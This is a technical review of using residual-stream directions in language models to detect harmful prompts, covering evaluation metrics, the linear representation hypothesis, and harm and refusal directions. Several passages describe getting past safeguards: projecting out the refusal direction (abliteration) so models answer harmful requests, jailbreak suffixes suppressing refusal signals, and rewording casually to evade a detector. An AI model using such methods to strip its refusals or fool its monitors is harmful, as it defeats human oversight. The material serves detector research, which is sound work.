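# Residual-stream geometry as a detection signal: directions, subspaces and activation baselines in transformer models

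## The residual stream and how a detector is scored

Residual-stream geometry is the study of the lengths and directions of a language model's internal vectors, and the distances between them, as the model processes text. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks built from a stack of layers. At each token position, every layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. Researchers call the value of this vector on a given input an activation.

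Activations for harmful and harmless requests separate along certain directions, and researchers have turned such directions into detectors. A detector computes one number from an activation and raises an alarm when the number passes a threshold. Two claims about these detectors are often made together but need separate evidence. One is that a detector can recognise a known kind of harm after training on labelled examples of it. The other is that distance from normal activations is a warning sign by itself, even without examples of what the detector should catch.

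### How a transformer builds the vector

A transformer first cuts the text into tokens and looks up a row of numbers for each one in a table, the embedding matrix. This row is the first state of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer then updates it. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, give the update in a form that leaves out some normalisation and position terms:

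$$h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + \text{attention} + \text{MLP}$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the vector at one token position after layer $l$. The attention term is a weighted mixture of information from the current and earlier tokens, and attention is the only step that moves information between positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) term comes from a small network that works on each position separately. This network multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

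Because the update is a sum, the stream at any layer equals the original embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the stream does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it. Each layer takes its input from the stream through one matrix multiplication and adds its result back through another. That result stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. A later layer can therefore act on the fact that a request is dangerous only if that fact is present in the stream at some position, in some form, which is the main reason to look for it there.

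Information can be present in the stream and still be hard to read. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, which is few for the amount of information it carries. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the layers so far contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe the usual hypothesis for how networks represent so much, called superposition. The network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them almost perpendicular directions, which causes some interference. If that is right, any reading along one direction also picks up a little of many other features.

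Reading the stream is also practical because it adds little computation. The model already computes these vectors to answer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes preparing such detectors for Google's Gemini models, notes that the only additional computation is running the probe (a small classifier trained on activations).

### Length, projection and angle

Elhage and colleagues note that the stream has no privileged basis. One could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and the model would behave exactly as before. A single coordinate, the 417th say, therefore has no special claim to mean anything, and most work looks at directions instead. (The linear representation hypothesis, that models encode many concepts as directions, goes a step further.)

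This section relies mainly on four quantities, which a two-dimensional example can illustrate. The example uses an activation $x = (3, 4)$ and a direction $w = (0.8, 0.6)$.

The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The norm of $x$ is $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$, and the norm of $w$ is 1, so $w$ is a unit vector. The dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results: $x \cdot w = 3 \times 0.8 + 4 \times 0.6 = 4.8$. Because $w$ has length 1, the dot product is also the projection of $x$ onto $w$, the length of the part of $x$ that lies along $w$. Dividing the dot product by both norms gives the cosine of the angle between $x$ and $w$, $4.8 / 5 = 0.96$, so the angle is about 16°.

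Doubling the activation to $(6, 8)$ doubles the projection to 9.6 but leaves the angle at 16°. A detector that scores by projection is therefore sensitive to the length of the activation, unlike one that scores by angle.

Researchers also "project out" a direction, which means subtracting the part of $x$ that lies along it. Here that part is $4.8 \times (0.8, 0.6) = (3.84, 2.88)$, and subtracting it leaves $(-0.84, 1.12)$, which has no component along $w$. If a detector still works after this, it was not relying on $w$ alone.

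Two directions picked at random in a space of 1,000 dimensions are almost always within about five degrees of perpendicular, so an angle of 73° is smaller than chance would produce, even though it looks wide.

### Getting one vector out of a whole prompt

A 40-token prompt in a 24-layer model produces 960 activation vectors, one for each layer at each position. A detector usually takes a single vector as input, so it matters how the 960 are reduced to one. The set of choices for doing this is called the extraction protocol.

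The first choice is the layer, which researchers commonly pick by trying every layer on a small validation set. The second is the token position. The last token is a natural candidate because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the final position has access to the entire prompt. The alternative is to pool over positions. Max-pooling takes the largest value of each coordinate over all the tokens. The resulting vector usually occurs at no position in the prompt, and it depends on the coordinate axes, which have no special status in the architecture, but the method still works fairly well. The last choice is whether to use the raw text or wrap it in the chat template, the fixed markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. With the template, the last token is the point at which the model is about to answer.

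In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted directions separating harmful from harmless prompts in twelve small models (0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters). In the four chat models, the detection rate depended heavily on the prompt format and on how activations were pooled across tokens. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, last-token extraction from raw text caught 69% of harmful ones, max-pooling over raw text caught 81%, and last-token extraction with the chat template caught 91%.

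The direction also depends on the extraction protocol, so a description of a model's "harm direction" is incomplete without it. With the template in both cases and at the same layer, max-pooled and last-token vectors gave directions about 73° apart. These are closer than random directions would typically be, but each has a component of only about 0.3 along the other. Each still separated harmful from harmless prompts when applied to the other protocol's vectors. Llorente-Saguer concludes that a probe finds a direction that works for one way of extracting activations, which does not prove that it has found the feature the model itself uses.

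### What the prompts contain

A detector can learn only what its examples contain, so this report distinguishes misuse from manipulation. Misuse is a user seeking help with something harmful, whether or not the request is disguised. Manipulation is altering a model or what it processes, by planting an instruction in a document it will read, using a jailbreak (wording designed to get past its refusals), installing a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off), or changing its activations directly. Someone who plainly asks for a phishing email is misusing the model without manipulating it. If a web page contains hidden text telling an assistant to forward its user's mail, the page manipulates the model, but the user has not misused it. Using a jailbreak to get help with something harmful is both.

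The standard harmful prompt sets are mostly about misuse. AdvBench (Zou and colleagues, 2023) holds 520 direct harmful instructions. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) has 510 harmful behaviours, of which detector studies often use the 200 "standard" ones, which have no accompanying context or image. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 100 misuse requests with a harmless one on the same topic. These misuse requests are written without jailbreak wording, which is kept in a separate repository. A good score "on JailbreakBench" may therefore involve no jailbreaks, as was the case in Llorente-Saguer's tests.

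For harmless prompts, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) provides 52,000 ordinary instructions, generated by prompting OpenAI's text-davinci-003. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that sound alarming, such as how to build a weapon in Minecraft, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast.

These sets are not fully independent. Mazeika and colleagues modelled the standard HarmBench behaviours on AdvBench and one other set, and 18% of the JailbreakBench requests come from AdvBench, so a study that trains on AdvBench and tests on the other two shows transfer between related datasets. Punctuation can also affect the results. Every AdvBench prompt ends in a full stop and hardly any Alpaca instruction does, and Llorente-Saguer found that a classifier could separate the two sets almost perfectly using only the final punctuation. Results from a study that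 leaves the punctuation in may therefore reflect this difference. Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation before measuring anything.

### AUROC and TPR at 1% FPR

Choosing a threshold means trading off two rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Plotting TPR against FPR for all thresholds gives the ROC curve. The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

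Suppose three harmful prompts score 9, 7 and 4, and three harmless ones score 6, 3 and 1. The harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. If no false alarms are allowed, the threshold must be above 6, and the detector catches two of the three harmful prompts.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. TPR at 1% FPR measures how much the detector still catches at one strict threshold. The case for reporting this kind of number also applies outside harm detection. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) studied attacks that guess whether a given example was in a model's training data, and found that most earlier attacks did poorly when measured at false-positive rates of 0.1% or less.

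Llorente-Saguer's results show how much the two measures can differ. The first three rows below are averages over the twelve small models, and the other rows give results for publicly available safety classifiers on the same prompts.

| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Direction optimised for ranking | 0.982 | 0.797 |
| Direction from harmless mean to harmful mean | 0.975 | 0.706 |
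| Angle to a fitted direction | 0.962 | 0.607 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.932 |
| Latent Guard (activation probe) | 0.959 | 0.576 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 0.939 | 0.304 |

ShieldGemma has an AUROC of 0.94, but at 1% FPR it misses about 70% of the harmful prompts. AUROC ranks these seven detectors in the same order as the detection rate at 1% FPR does, but it doesn't show how large the differences in that rate are.

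The stricter measure, TPR at 1% FPR, also has a weakness, because it depends on very few cases. The evaluation included 750 harmless prompts, so the seven or eight highest-scoring ones determine the 1% threshold. Small differences in this measure between studies are probably not very informative.

### Why 1% is a lot

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and runs a detector with 80% TPR at 1% FPR. It catches 80 of the harmful requests. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Of 10,079 alarms in total, 80 are right, or under 1%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful,

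$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

Raising the TPR to 100% would barely help here, since it would add only 20 correct alarms. To make half the alarms correct at 80% TPR, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, or one harmless request in 12,500. Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, arguing that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system.

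Harm is sometimes more common than that, and the share of correct alarms then rises quickly. At 1% prevalence, about 45% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Measured systems can do worse. *SITO* (2026), an outside test of a commercial text-safety service, estimates that at 1% prevalence between 18% and 36% of flags would be correct in three of six harm categories. In the other three, the service flagged no harmless cases, but each category had fewer than 120 harmless English cases, so the false-positive rate could still be 3.2%. At that rate, only one flag in five would be correct.

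A detector with a 1% FPR can still be a good first filter if a slower, more accurate check reviews what it flags, but it is a bad basis for blocking users automatically. In the worked example, it narrows a million requests to about ten thousand and keeps 80 of the 100 that matter.

A 1% FPR also applies only to the collection of harmless prompts it was measured on. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set thresholds to flag 1% of 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged 2.0 to 3.6% of a similarly filtered pool from another collection, LMSYS-Chat. At those rates, the example above would produce roughly 20,000 to 36,000 false alarms instead of 9,999. Harmless requests on dangerous topics are even harder to classify correctly. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), activation probes that rarely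 blocked harmless requests on one benchmark blocked more legitimate requests when these shared a topic with harmful ones. Even the reference probes blocked between 9 and 18 of 70 harmless requests.

### With labelled examples or without

All the detectors in the table learned from labelled harmful examples. The other approach gives each new activation an anomaly score, which measures how far it lies from a baseline of activations taken as normal. This requires no labelled attacks, so it can be used for kinds of attack that do not exist yet. But a harmless input, such as a poem in Icelandic, may also produce an unusual activation, and the score alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

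Llorente-Saguer ran both approaches on the same prompts. The labelled directions averaged an AUROC above 0.96. The unlabelled scores, among them the angle between a prompt's activation and the average ordinary activation, stayed below 0.78 on every model, and at 1% FPR they caught fewer than 5% of harmful prompts. The unlabelled results are also somewhat generous, because Llorente-Saguer flipped the sign of any score that ranked harmless prompts above harmful ones, and knowing when to do that requires labels. But the unlabelled scores were simple, and their baseline was only 100 Alpaca instructions. The harmful prompts were also plain requests in clean English, which may not produce unusual activations. A planted instruction or a backdoor could affect activations quite differently.

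## Concepts as directions

A detector that scores prompts by projection works only if activations shift along its direction when the concept is present. It therefore relies on the linear representation hypothesis, at least for that one concept. The hypothesis goes back to word embeddings, the vectors that earlier language models assigned to single words. Subtracting the vector for "queen" from "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", so the difference could serve as a gender direction. However, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, solved 75% of such analogies on one benchmark but under 30% on a larger one.

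### The strong and weak forms

The strong form of the hypothesis holds that neural networks represent all the features they use as directions, and the weak form holds that they represent some features this way. One counterexample would refute the strong form, but Lee and colleagues point out that almost nothing can refute the weak form, because it allows for features that are not linear. They propose stating the claim for a single model, layer, feature and collection of inputs. The claim then holds if a linear function of the activation predicts the feature with an error below a stated tolerance.

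This narrower claim matters for detection because it can be tested. For example, an experiment can check whether a linear score at layer 14 of a particular model separates two particular sets of prompts with under 2% error. The claim that language models represent harm linearly is too vague to test.

Some of the best evidence for the weak form comes from models trained on the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to predict legal moves from earlier moves, without giving it the board or the rules. Small nonlinear networks recovered the board from the model's activations well, but linear probes did so badly, which suggested that the model stored the board nonlinearly.

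Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, got a different result from the same model by changing the labels. They labelled each square as the current player's, the opponent's or empty, rather than black, white or empty. Linear probes then got up to 99.6% of squares right, compared with 75% using the colour labels and 62% from always guessing each square's most common state. A disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't combine two facts in that way.

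Nanda and colleagues also edited the model's internal representation of the board. They added the direction for "mine" or "yours" on a chosen square at every layer, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10 with it. The board representation doesn't fully explain the model's play, because late in the game the model often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board.

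The Othello case is a reason to interpret a failed linear probe cautiously. A probe for "harmful" may fail because the human labels divide requests differently from the model. But some relations may not be linear under any labels. Lee and colleagues describe a study of two language models in which the relation between countries and their capitals was linear but the one between companies and their chief executives was not. Linear relations tended to appear for pairs that often occurred together in the training data. Rare kinds of harm might similarly be harder to detect with a direction, though this is a guess.

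### Days of the week

The best-known counterexample to the strong form comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024), which reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week, and also the months, in order around a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, but so does any pair of unrelated features plotted against each other. The paper therefore calls a feature irreducible only if no rotation and shift can split it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. A place's latitude and longitude might not form an irreducible feature, because each could vary independently of the other.

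They also checked whether models use the circle. On 49 prompts of the form "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. They then moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 of the 49 right, so a model can have a geometric structure without being able to use it for the obvious task.

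The circle lies in a plane, so Engels and colleagues still call it linear in that wider sense. It contradicts only the claim that every feature is one-dimensional. More recent work suggests that even this contradiction is milder than it looked. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved an early-layer activation of Llama-3.1-8B around the circle at constant speed. The model's behaviour hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. When a prompt hedged between two days ("Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday"), the activation stayed near one day's spoke and moved inwards, rather than settling between the two days on the circle. Its radius was 21–27% smaller at an even split than in a fully committed prompt.

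Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle, with nothing meaningful between them. They add that low sensitivity to small changes may not be a fully reliable sign of such a state. If they are right, each day of the week has something close to its own direction, and the seven directions share a plane. The strong form still looks false, since the survey also lists spirals for numbers in addition problems and concentric shells for token position in a recurrent network. But a harm detector only needs one concept to be linear enough, in one model, on the inputs it will receive.

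### Three ways to estimate a direction

Suppose a researcher has activations from harmful and harmless prompts, all extracted with the same protocol. The simplest direction is the difference of the class means, $d = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, where $\mu_1$ is the average harmful activation and $\mu_0$ the average harmless one. This ignores how widely each class spreads around its mean. The Fisher direction corrects for the spread:

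$$w = \Sigma^{-1} d$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance matrix, which measures how much activations of the same class vary in each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to coordinates in which activations of the same class vary widely.

Suppose activations have only two coordinates and the class means differ by $(2, 2)$. Within each class, the first coordinate has variance 4, the second has variance 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated.

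The mean difference points along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The class means are $2\sqrt{2} = 2.83$ apart when projected onto this direction. The projections have variance $(4 + 0.25)/2 = 2.125$ and standard deviation 1.46, so the classes are $2.83/1.46 = 1.94$ standard deviations apart.

The Fisher direction is $(2/4,\ 2/0.25) = (0.5, 8)$. The scores of the class means now differ by $0.5 \times 2 + 8 \times 2 = 17$. The variance is $0.5^2 \times 4 + 8^2 \times 0.25 = 17$, so the standard deviation is 4.12 and the means are $17/4.12 = 4.12$ standard deviations apart. The separation improves because this direction relies mostly on the second coordinate, where the means differ by the same amount as in the first but the noise is much smaller.

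If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution, these separations translate directly into the measures from the previous section:

| Direction | Separation (standard deviations) | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 1.94 | 0.915 | 0.35 |
| Compromise ($\lambda = 2.125$) | 3.01 | 0.983 | 0.75 |
| Fisher | 4.12 | 0.998 | 0.96 |

The middle row is a practical compromise. A stream with 4,096 dimensions has a covariance matrix with over eight million distinct entries, and a few hundred prompts can't pin them down. With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated matrix doesn't even have an inverse. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, deal with this by adding a constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal:

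$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} d$$

A very large $\lambda$ gives back the mean difference. As $\lambda$ gets smaller, the correction for spread gets stronger. The table sets $\lambda$ to 2.125, the average of the two variances.

The third common method, logistic regression, finds the $w$ and $b$ for which $1/(1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)})$ best predicts the probability that activation $x$ belongs to the harmful class. Sadeghi and Becker note that if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, logistic regression has the same ideal direction as Fisher's method. When there are fewer examples than dimensions and the classes are perfectly separable, a lightly penalised fit instead tends towards the direction with the widest gap between the classes. Only the examples nearest the gap determine that direction. Different methods can therefore give noticeably different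 "harm directions" from the same prompts.

The choice of direction may matter less on real activations than in the worked example. In Llorente-Saguer's tests, the mean difference ranked prompts almost as well as the direction optimised for ranking, though it caught fewer harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate.

None of these methods can separate the difference the researcher intended from other differences between the two classes. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared reasoning problems with factual questions in Qwen3-0.6B, using 400 prompts from sets matched for length. The mean difference at the best layer reached an AUROC of 1.00, as did a probe using all 1,024 dimensions. But a classifier using only the words of the prompts reached 0.99, so the perfect score is very weak evidence that the direction tracks reasoning. Harm datasets carry the same risk, as the full stops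 in AdvBench show, and a word-based baseline is a simple way to check for it.

### When an angle means something

In the worked example, the mean difference and the Fisher direction are about 41° apart. Halving the first coordinate and doubling the second makes both variances 1 and the mean difference $(1, 4)$. The covariance matrix is then the identity, so the Fisher direction is also $(1, 4)$. The angle between them is now zero, although the prompts and the information in the activations are unchanged.

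The Fisher scores haven't changed either. An activation at $(1, 1)$ scored $0.5 + 8 = 8.5$ in the old coordinates. In the new ones it lies at $(0.5, 2)$ and scores $0.5 \times 1 + 2 \times 4 = 8.5$. The scores match because a probe transforms differently from a mean difference. A mean difference is a displacement between two points, so if every activation $x$ becomes $Ax$, the displacement $d$ becomes $Ad$. A probe maps activations to numbers, and to keep those numbers the same, $w$ has to become $A^{-\top}w$ (the inverse of $A$, transposed, times $w$). Both are stored as lists of the same length, so they are easy to confuse.

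Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, build a general argument on this distinction. They argue that a claim about a representation is incomplete until it specifies which changes of coordinates count as mere redescription. Mathematicians call such a set of changes a symmetry group. The more changes the group allows, the fewer quantities keep their meaning:

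| Allowed changes, besides shifts | What stays the same | Use in a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map | Dimension of a subspace, whether one contains another | Scores of a probe adjusted to match |
| Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | Angles between directions | Comparing two directions |
| Rotation and reflection only | Lengths and distances | Thresholds on norm or distance |

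*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that applying an invertible matrix to the tokens' unembedding vectors, and its inverse transpose to the activations they are multiplied with, leaves every output probability the same. This transformation can change the angles between vectors, so the outputs alone can't determine which angles are right.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, respond by choosing a particular inner product. An inner product generalizes the dot product to $x^\top M y$, for a suitable matrix $M$, and determines lengths and angles. Their "causal inner product" makes two concepts perpendicular whenever they are causally separable. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) defines causal separability to mean that intervening on one concept doesn't affect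 the distribution of the other. For example, gender and language are causally separable because changing "king" to "queen" and changing English to French are independent edits. Under the causal inner product, Park and colleagues can build both probes and steering vectors from the same word pairs, and they tested this on LLaMA-2. The change of coordinates in the worked example did something similar by making the displacement and the probe coincide.

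This gives detectors only limited support. Lee and colleagues point out that the proofs cover only the last layer, while probing and steering usually work best in the middle layers. The evidence from right angles is also weak. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) reports that the orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it should not. Random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular anyway, and rescaling activations to have equal spread in every direction can add to the effect. Finding that "harm" and "refusal" are perpendicular would therefore be weak evidence that the model treats them as separate.

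A detector runs on one trained model, whose weights and coordinates are fixed. Yao and colleagues accept that the model's geometry is a fact about that model, and this is enough for most detectors. A threshold on an angle can work well there even if it means nothing for other models. Problems begin when someone applies a direction from one model to another, or to a later version of the same model.

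Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version further trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems. Probes newly fitted to the further-trained version still reached an AUROC of 1.00, but their directions had turned from the original ones by about 63° on average. At the final layer, the two versions' activations for the same prompt had an average cosine similarity of only 0.49, so some of the turn may come from a change in the whole space rather than in how the model handles this distinction. The result comes from one small model and one checkpoint that Nabi did not train, but it is a good reason to re-test a saved direction after every round of training.

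A direction found in one model can sometimes work in another if researchers convert it properly. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activations of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on neutral text, then used them to transfer probes and steering vectors, with a separate conversion rule for each. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes. Steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect than the probes did in 11 of 12 model pairs, though nine of the pairs were inconclusive by the preset criteria.

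### Predicting, steering and removing

Researchers make three claims about directions that need different tests. For a unit direction $w$:

- Predicting: the score $w \cdot x$ separates inputs with the concept from inputs without it.
- Steering: replacing $x$ with $x + aw$, for some strength $a$, changes the model's behaviour.
- Removing: projecting $w$ out of $x$ stops the behaviour.

A direction can predict without steering. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that combined a day with a clock time. Early hours moved the day's activation slightly towards the previous day on the circle and late hours towards the next, by up to 6.3°, where neighbouring days are 44–60° apart. Engels and colleagues had earlier taken such shifts as a sign that the circle encodes continuous time. But moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's departure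 time by less than 0.02 hours, about a minute. A push of the same length in a direction outside the circle moved the prediction by one to two hours. The position on the circle varied with the time of day, but the model did not appear to use it to predict the hour. (Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size, so the position would be a poor clock anyway.)

Even when a concept has directions for both prediction and steering, the best direction for each differs. Sadeghi and Becker tested directions between the Fisher direction and the mean difference for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. They compared steering directions at equal side effects, measured by how much steering changed the model's predictions on unrelated text. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for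 prediction.

The worked example shows why this can happen. The Fisher direction $(0.5, 8)$ is excellent for reading activations but terrible for changing them, because it points almost entirely along the low-variance second coordinate. A push along it that moves the first coordinate by 2, the difference between the class means, also moves the second by 32. That is 64 of the second coordinate's standard deviations, far outside the range the model normally processes.

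Steering also works unevenly across inputs. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "unknown" on trivia questions, abstentions rose by 18–44 percentage points where the models' wrong answers varied between attempts, but by only 2–5 points where the models kept repeating the same wrong answer.

Removal is a separate test because a direction can pass the other two even if it combines a component that affects the model's behaviour with one that doesn't. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation drives some behaviour and the second only tracks formal wording. The harmful training prompts happen to be formal and average $(1, 3)$, while the harmless ones average $(0, 0)$, so the mean difference is $(1, 3)$. This direction predicts well on similar prompts, and adding it changes the behaviour because it raises the first coordinate. But for a casually worded harmful prompt at $(1, 0)$,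 projecting out the direction leaves $(0.9, -0.3)$, so 90% of the first coordinate remains.

Removal tests can also mislead. A behaviour may persist after a direction is removed because the model has a backup route for the same information. Engels and colleagues guarded against this by averaging out the rest of the activation. A behaviour may also stop because the edit damaged the model generally, so removing a random direction is a useful comparison. Yao and colleagues note that adding the refusal direction and projecting it out both had an effect.

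A detector only needs a direction that predicts what it is meant to detect. Because it doesn't modify the model, it can raise correct alarms from a direction the model never uses, as long as the correlation holds. A system that edits activations to prevent harmful output needs evidence from steering or removal experiments for the particular edit it makes.

But the correlation has to hold on the inputs the detector will receive, including those from people trying to evade it. In the formality example, a typical harmful training prompt at $(1, 3)$ has a projection of 3.16, while the casual harmful prompt at $(1, 0)$ has a projection of 0.32, so a threshold halfway between the class means would miss it. An attacker could therefore evade this detector by writing casually, without weakening the attack. Evasion would be harder if the direction contained only what the model needs to produce the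 harmful behaviour, because hiding the signal would also weaken the behaviour. A successful removal test is some evidence that the direction has this property.

If removing a direction stops a model from refusing, the direction is necessary for refusal. A successful jailbreak may suppress that same signal, so a detector built on it could miss the most dangerous prompts. Removal tests are therefore a useful supplement when evaluating a detector, but it is more important to test its predictions on new prompts that vary in wording, length and disguise.

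## Directions for harm and refusal

The best-known safety direction in language models controls refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They subtracted the model's mean activation on harmless prompts from its mean activation on harmful ones. Later work has complicated the result, but most research on harm directions still starts from this calculation.

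### Adding and removing refusal

Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and took the difference between the two mean activations at every layer and every template token after the user's message. This gave one candidate direction for each combination of layer and token. On a separate set of prompts, they chose the candidate that best prevented refusals when removed and caused them when added, without changing the model's other behaviour much. They did not select for how well a direction separated harmful from harmless prompts.

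Projecting the chosen direction out at every layer and token made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful JailbreakBench requests, and many of the answers were unsafe. Adding it at one layer made them refuse ordinary Alpaca instructions. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

Editing a model's weights to remove the refusal direction has the same effect as removing the direction each time the model runs. Models edited this way, usually called abliterated models, are publicly available, so it is easy to test whether a harm detector depends on refusal.

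The direction doesn't account for all refusals. Llama-2's default system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) includes safety guidelines. The edited 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 23% of HarmBench requests with this prompt and 80% without it.

More than one direction can control refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises later work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed. Directions for safety refusals resembled each other more than they resembled those for refusals over missing abilities or unclear requests. But steering along any of the 11 directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

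The models refused nearly all the harmful prompts and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so the mean difference could reflect harm, refusal or both. A harm detector that uses this direction may therefore be detecting refusal.

### Harm and refusal at different tokens

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used prompts whose harmfulness did not match the model's response: harmful requests that it answered, and harmless ones, mostly alarming-sounding questions from XSTest, that it refused. They tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. In each model, they compared the activation at the last token of the user's instruction with the activation at the last token of the template, just before the answer. Both positions can attend to the whole instruction.

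At each position, they scored an activation $h$ by which of two groups it was closer to:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

Here each $\mu$ is the mean activation of a group of prompts for which the model behaved as intended. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests scored as harmful even when the model answered them, and harmless requests scored as harmless even when it refused them. At the end of the template, prompts instead grouped by whether the model refused them. In Llama 2, this change appeared only in later layers.

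Omitting the template tokens that follow the instruction also lowered refusal rates on AdvBench requests, from 96–100% to 59–85%. This suggests that part of the decision to refuse forms at those tokens.

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the template. On Llama 2, the cosine between them was about 0.1 (roughly 84°). Adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests. On Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals in 94% of cases at its best layer, and the refusal direction in 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect on the other two models. A refusal after steering therefore doesn't show which of the two directions caused it.

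To separate the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, the researchers followed each request with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, where the right answer is "No", adding the harmfulness direction moved answers towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

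This is strong evidence that the directions do different things. The harmfulness direction can't simply favour negative replies, because it produces refusals in one setting and "Certainly" in the other. The evidence about the refusal direction is a bit less clear. "No" is a typical way to begin a refusal, so the direction may just favour negative replies in general, but either way it is a poor measure of harm.

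The difference between harmfulness and refusal matters most for jailbreaks. Adversarial suffixes (strings of tokens optimised to make a model comply) and jailbreak templates generally pushed the refusal score below zero, but the harmfulness score sometimes stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes made the harmfulness score negative as well. A detector that uses the harmfulness score at the end of the instruction could therefore catch some jailbreaks that a detector based on the refusal score would miss.

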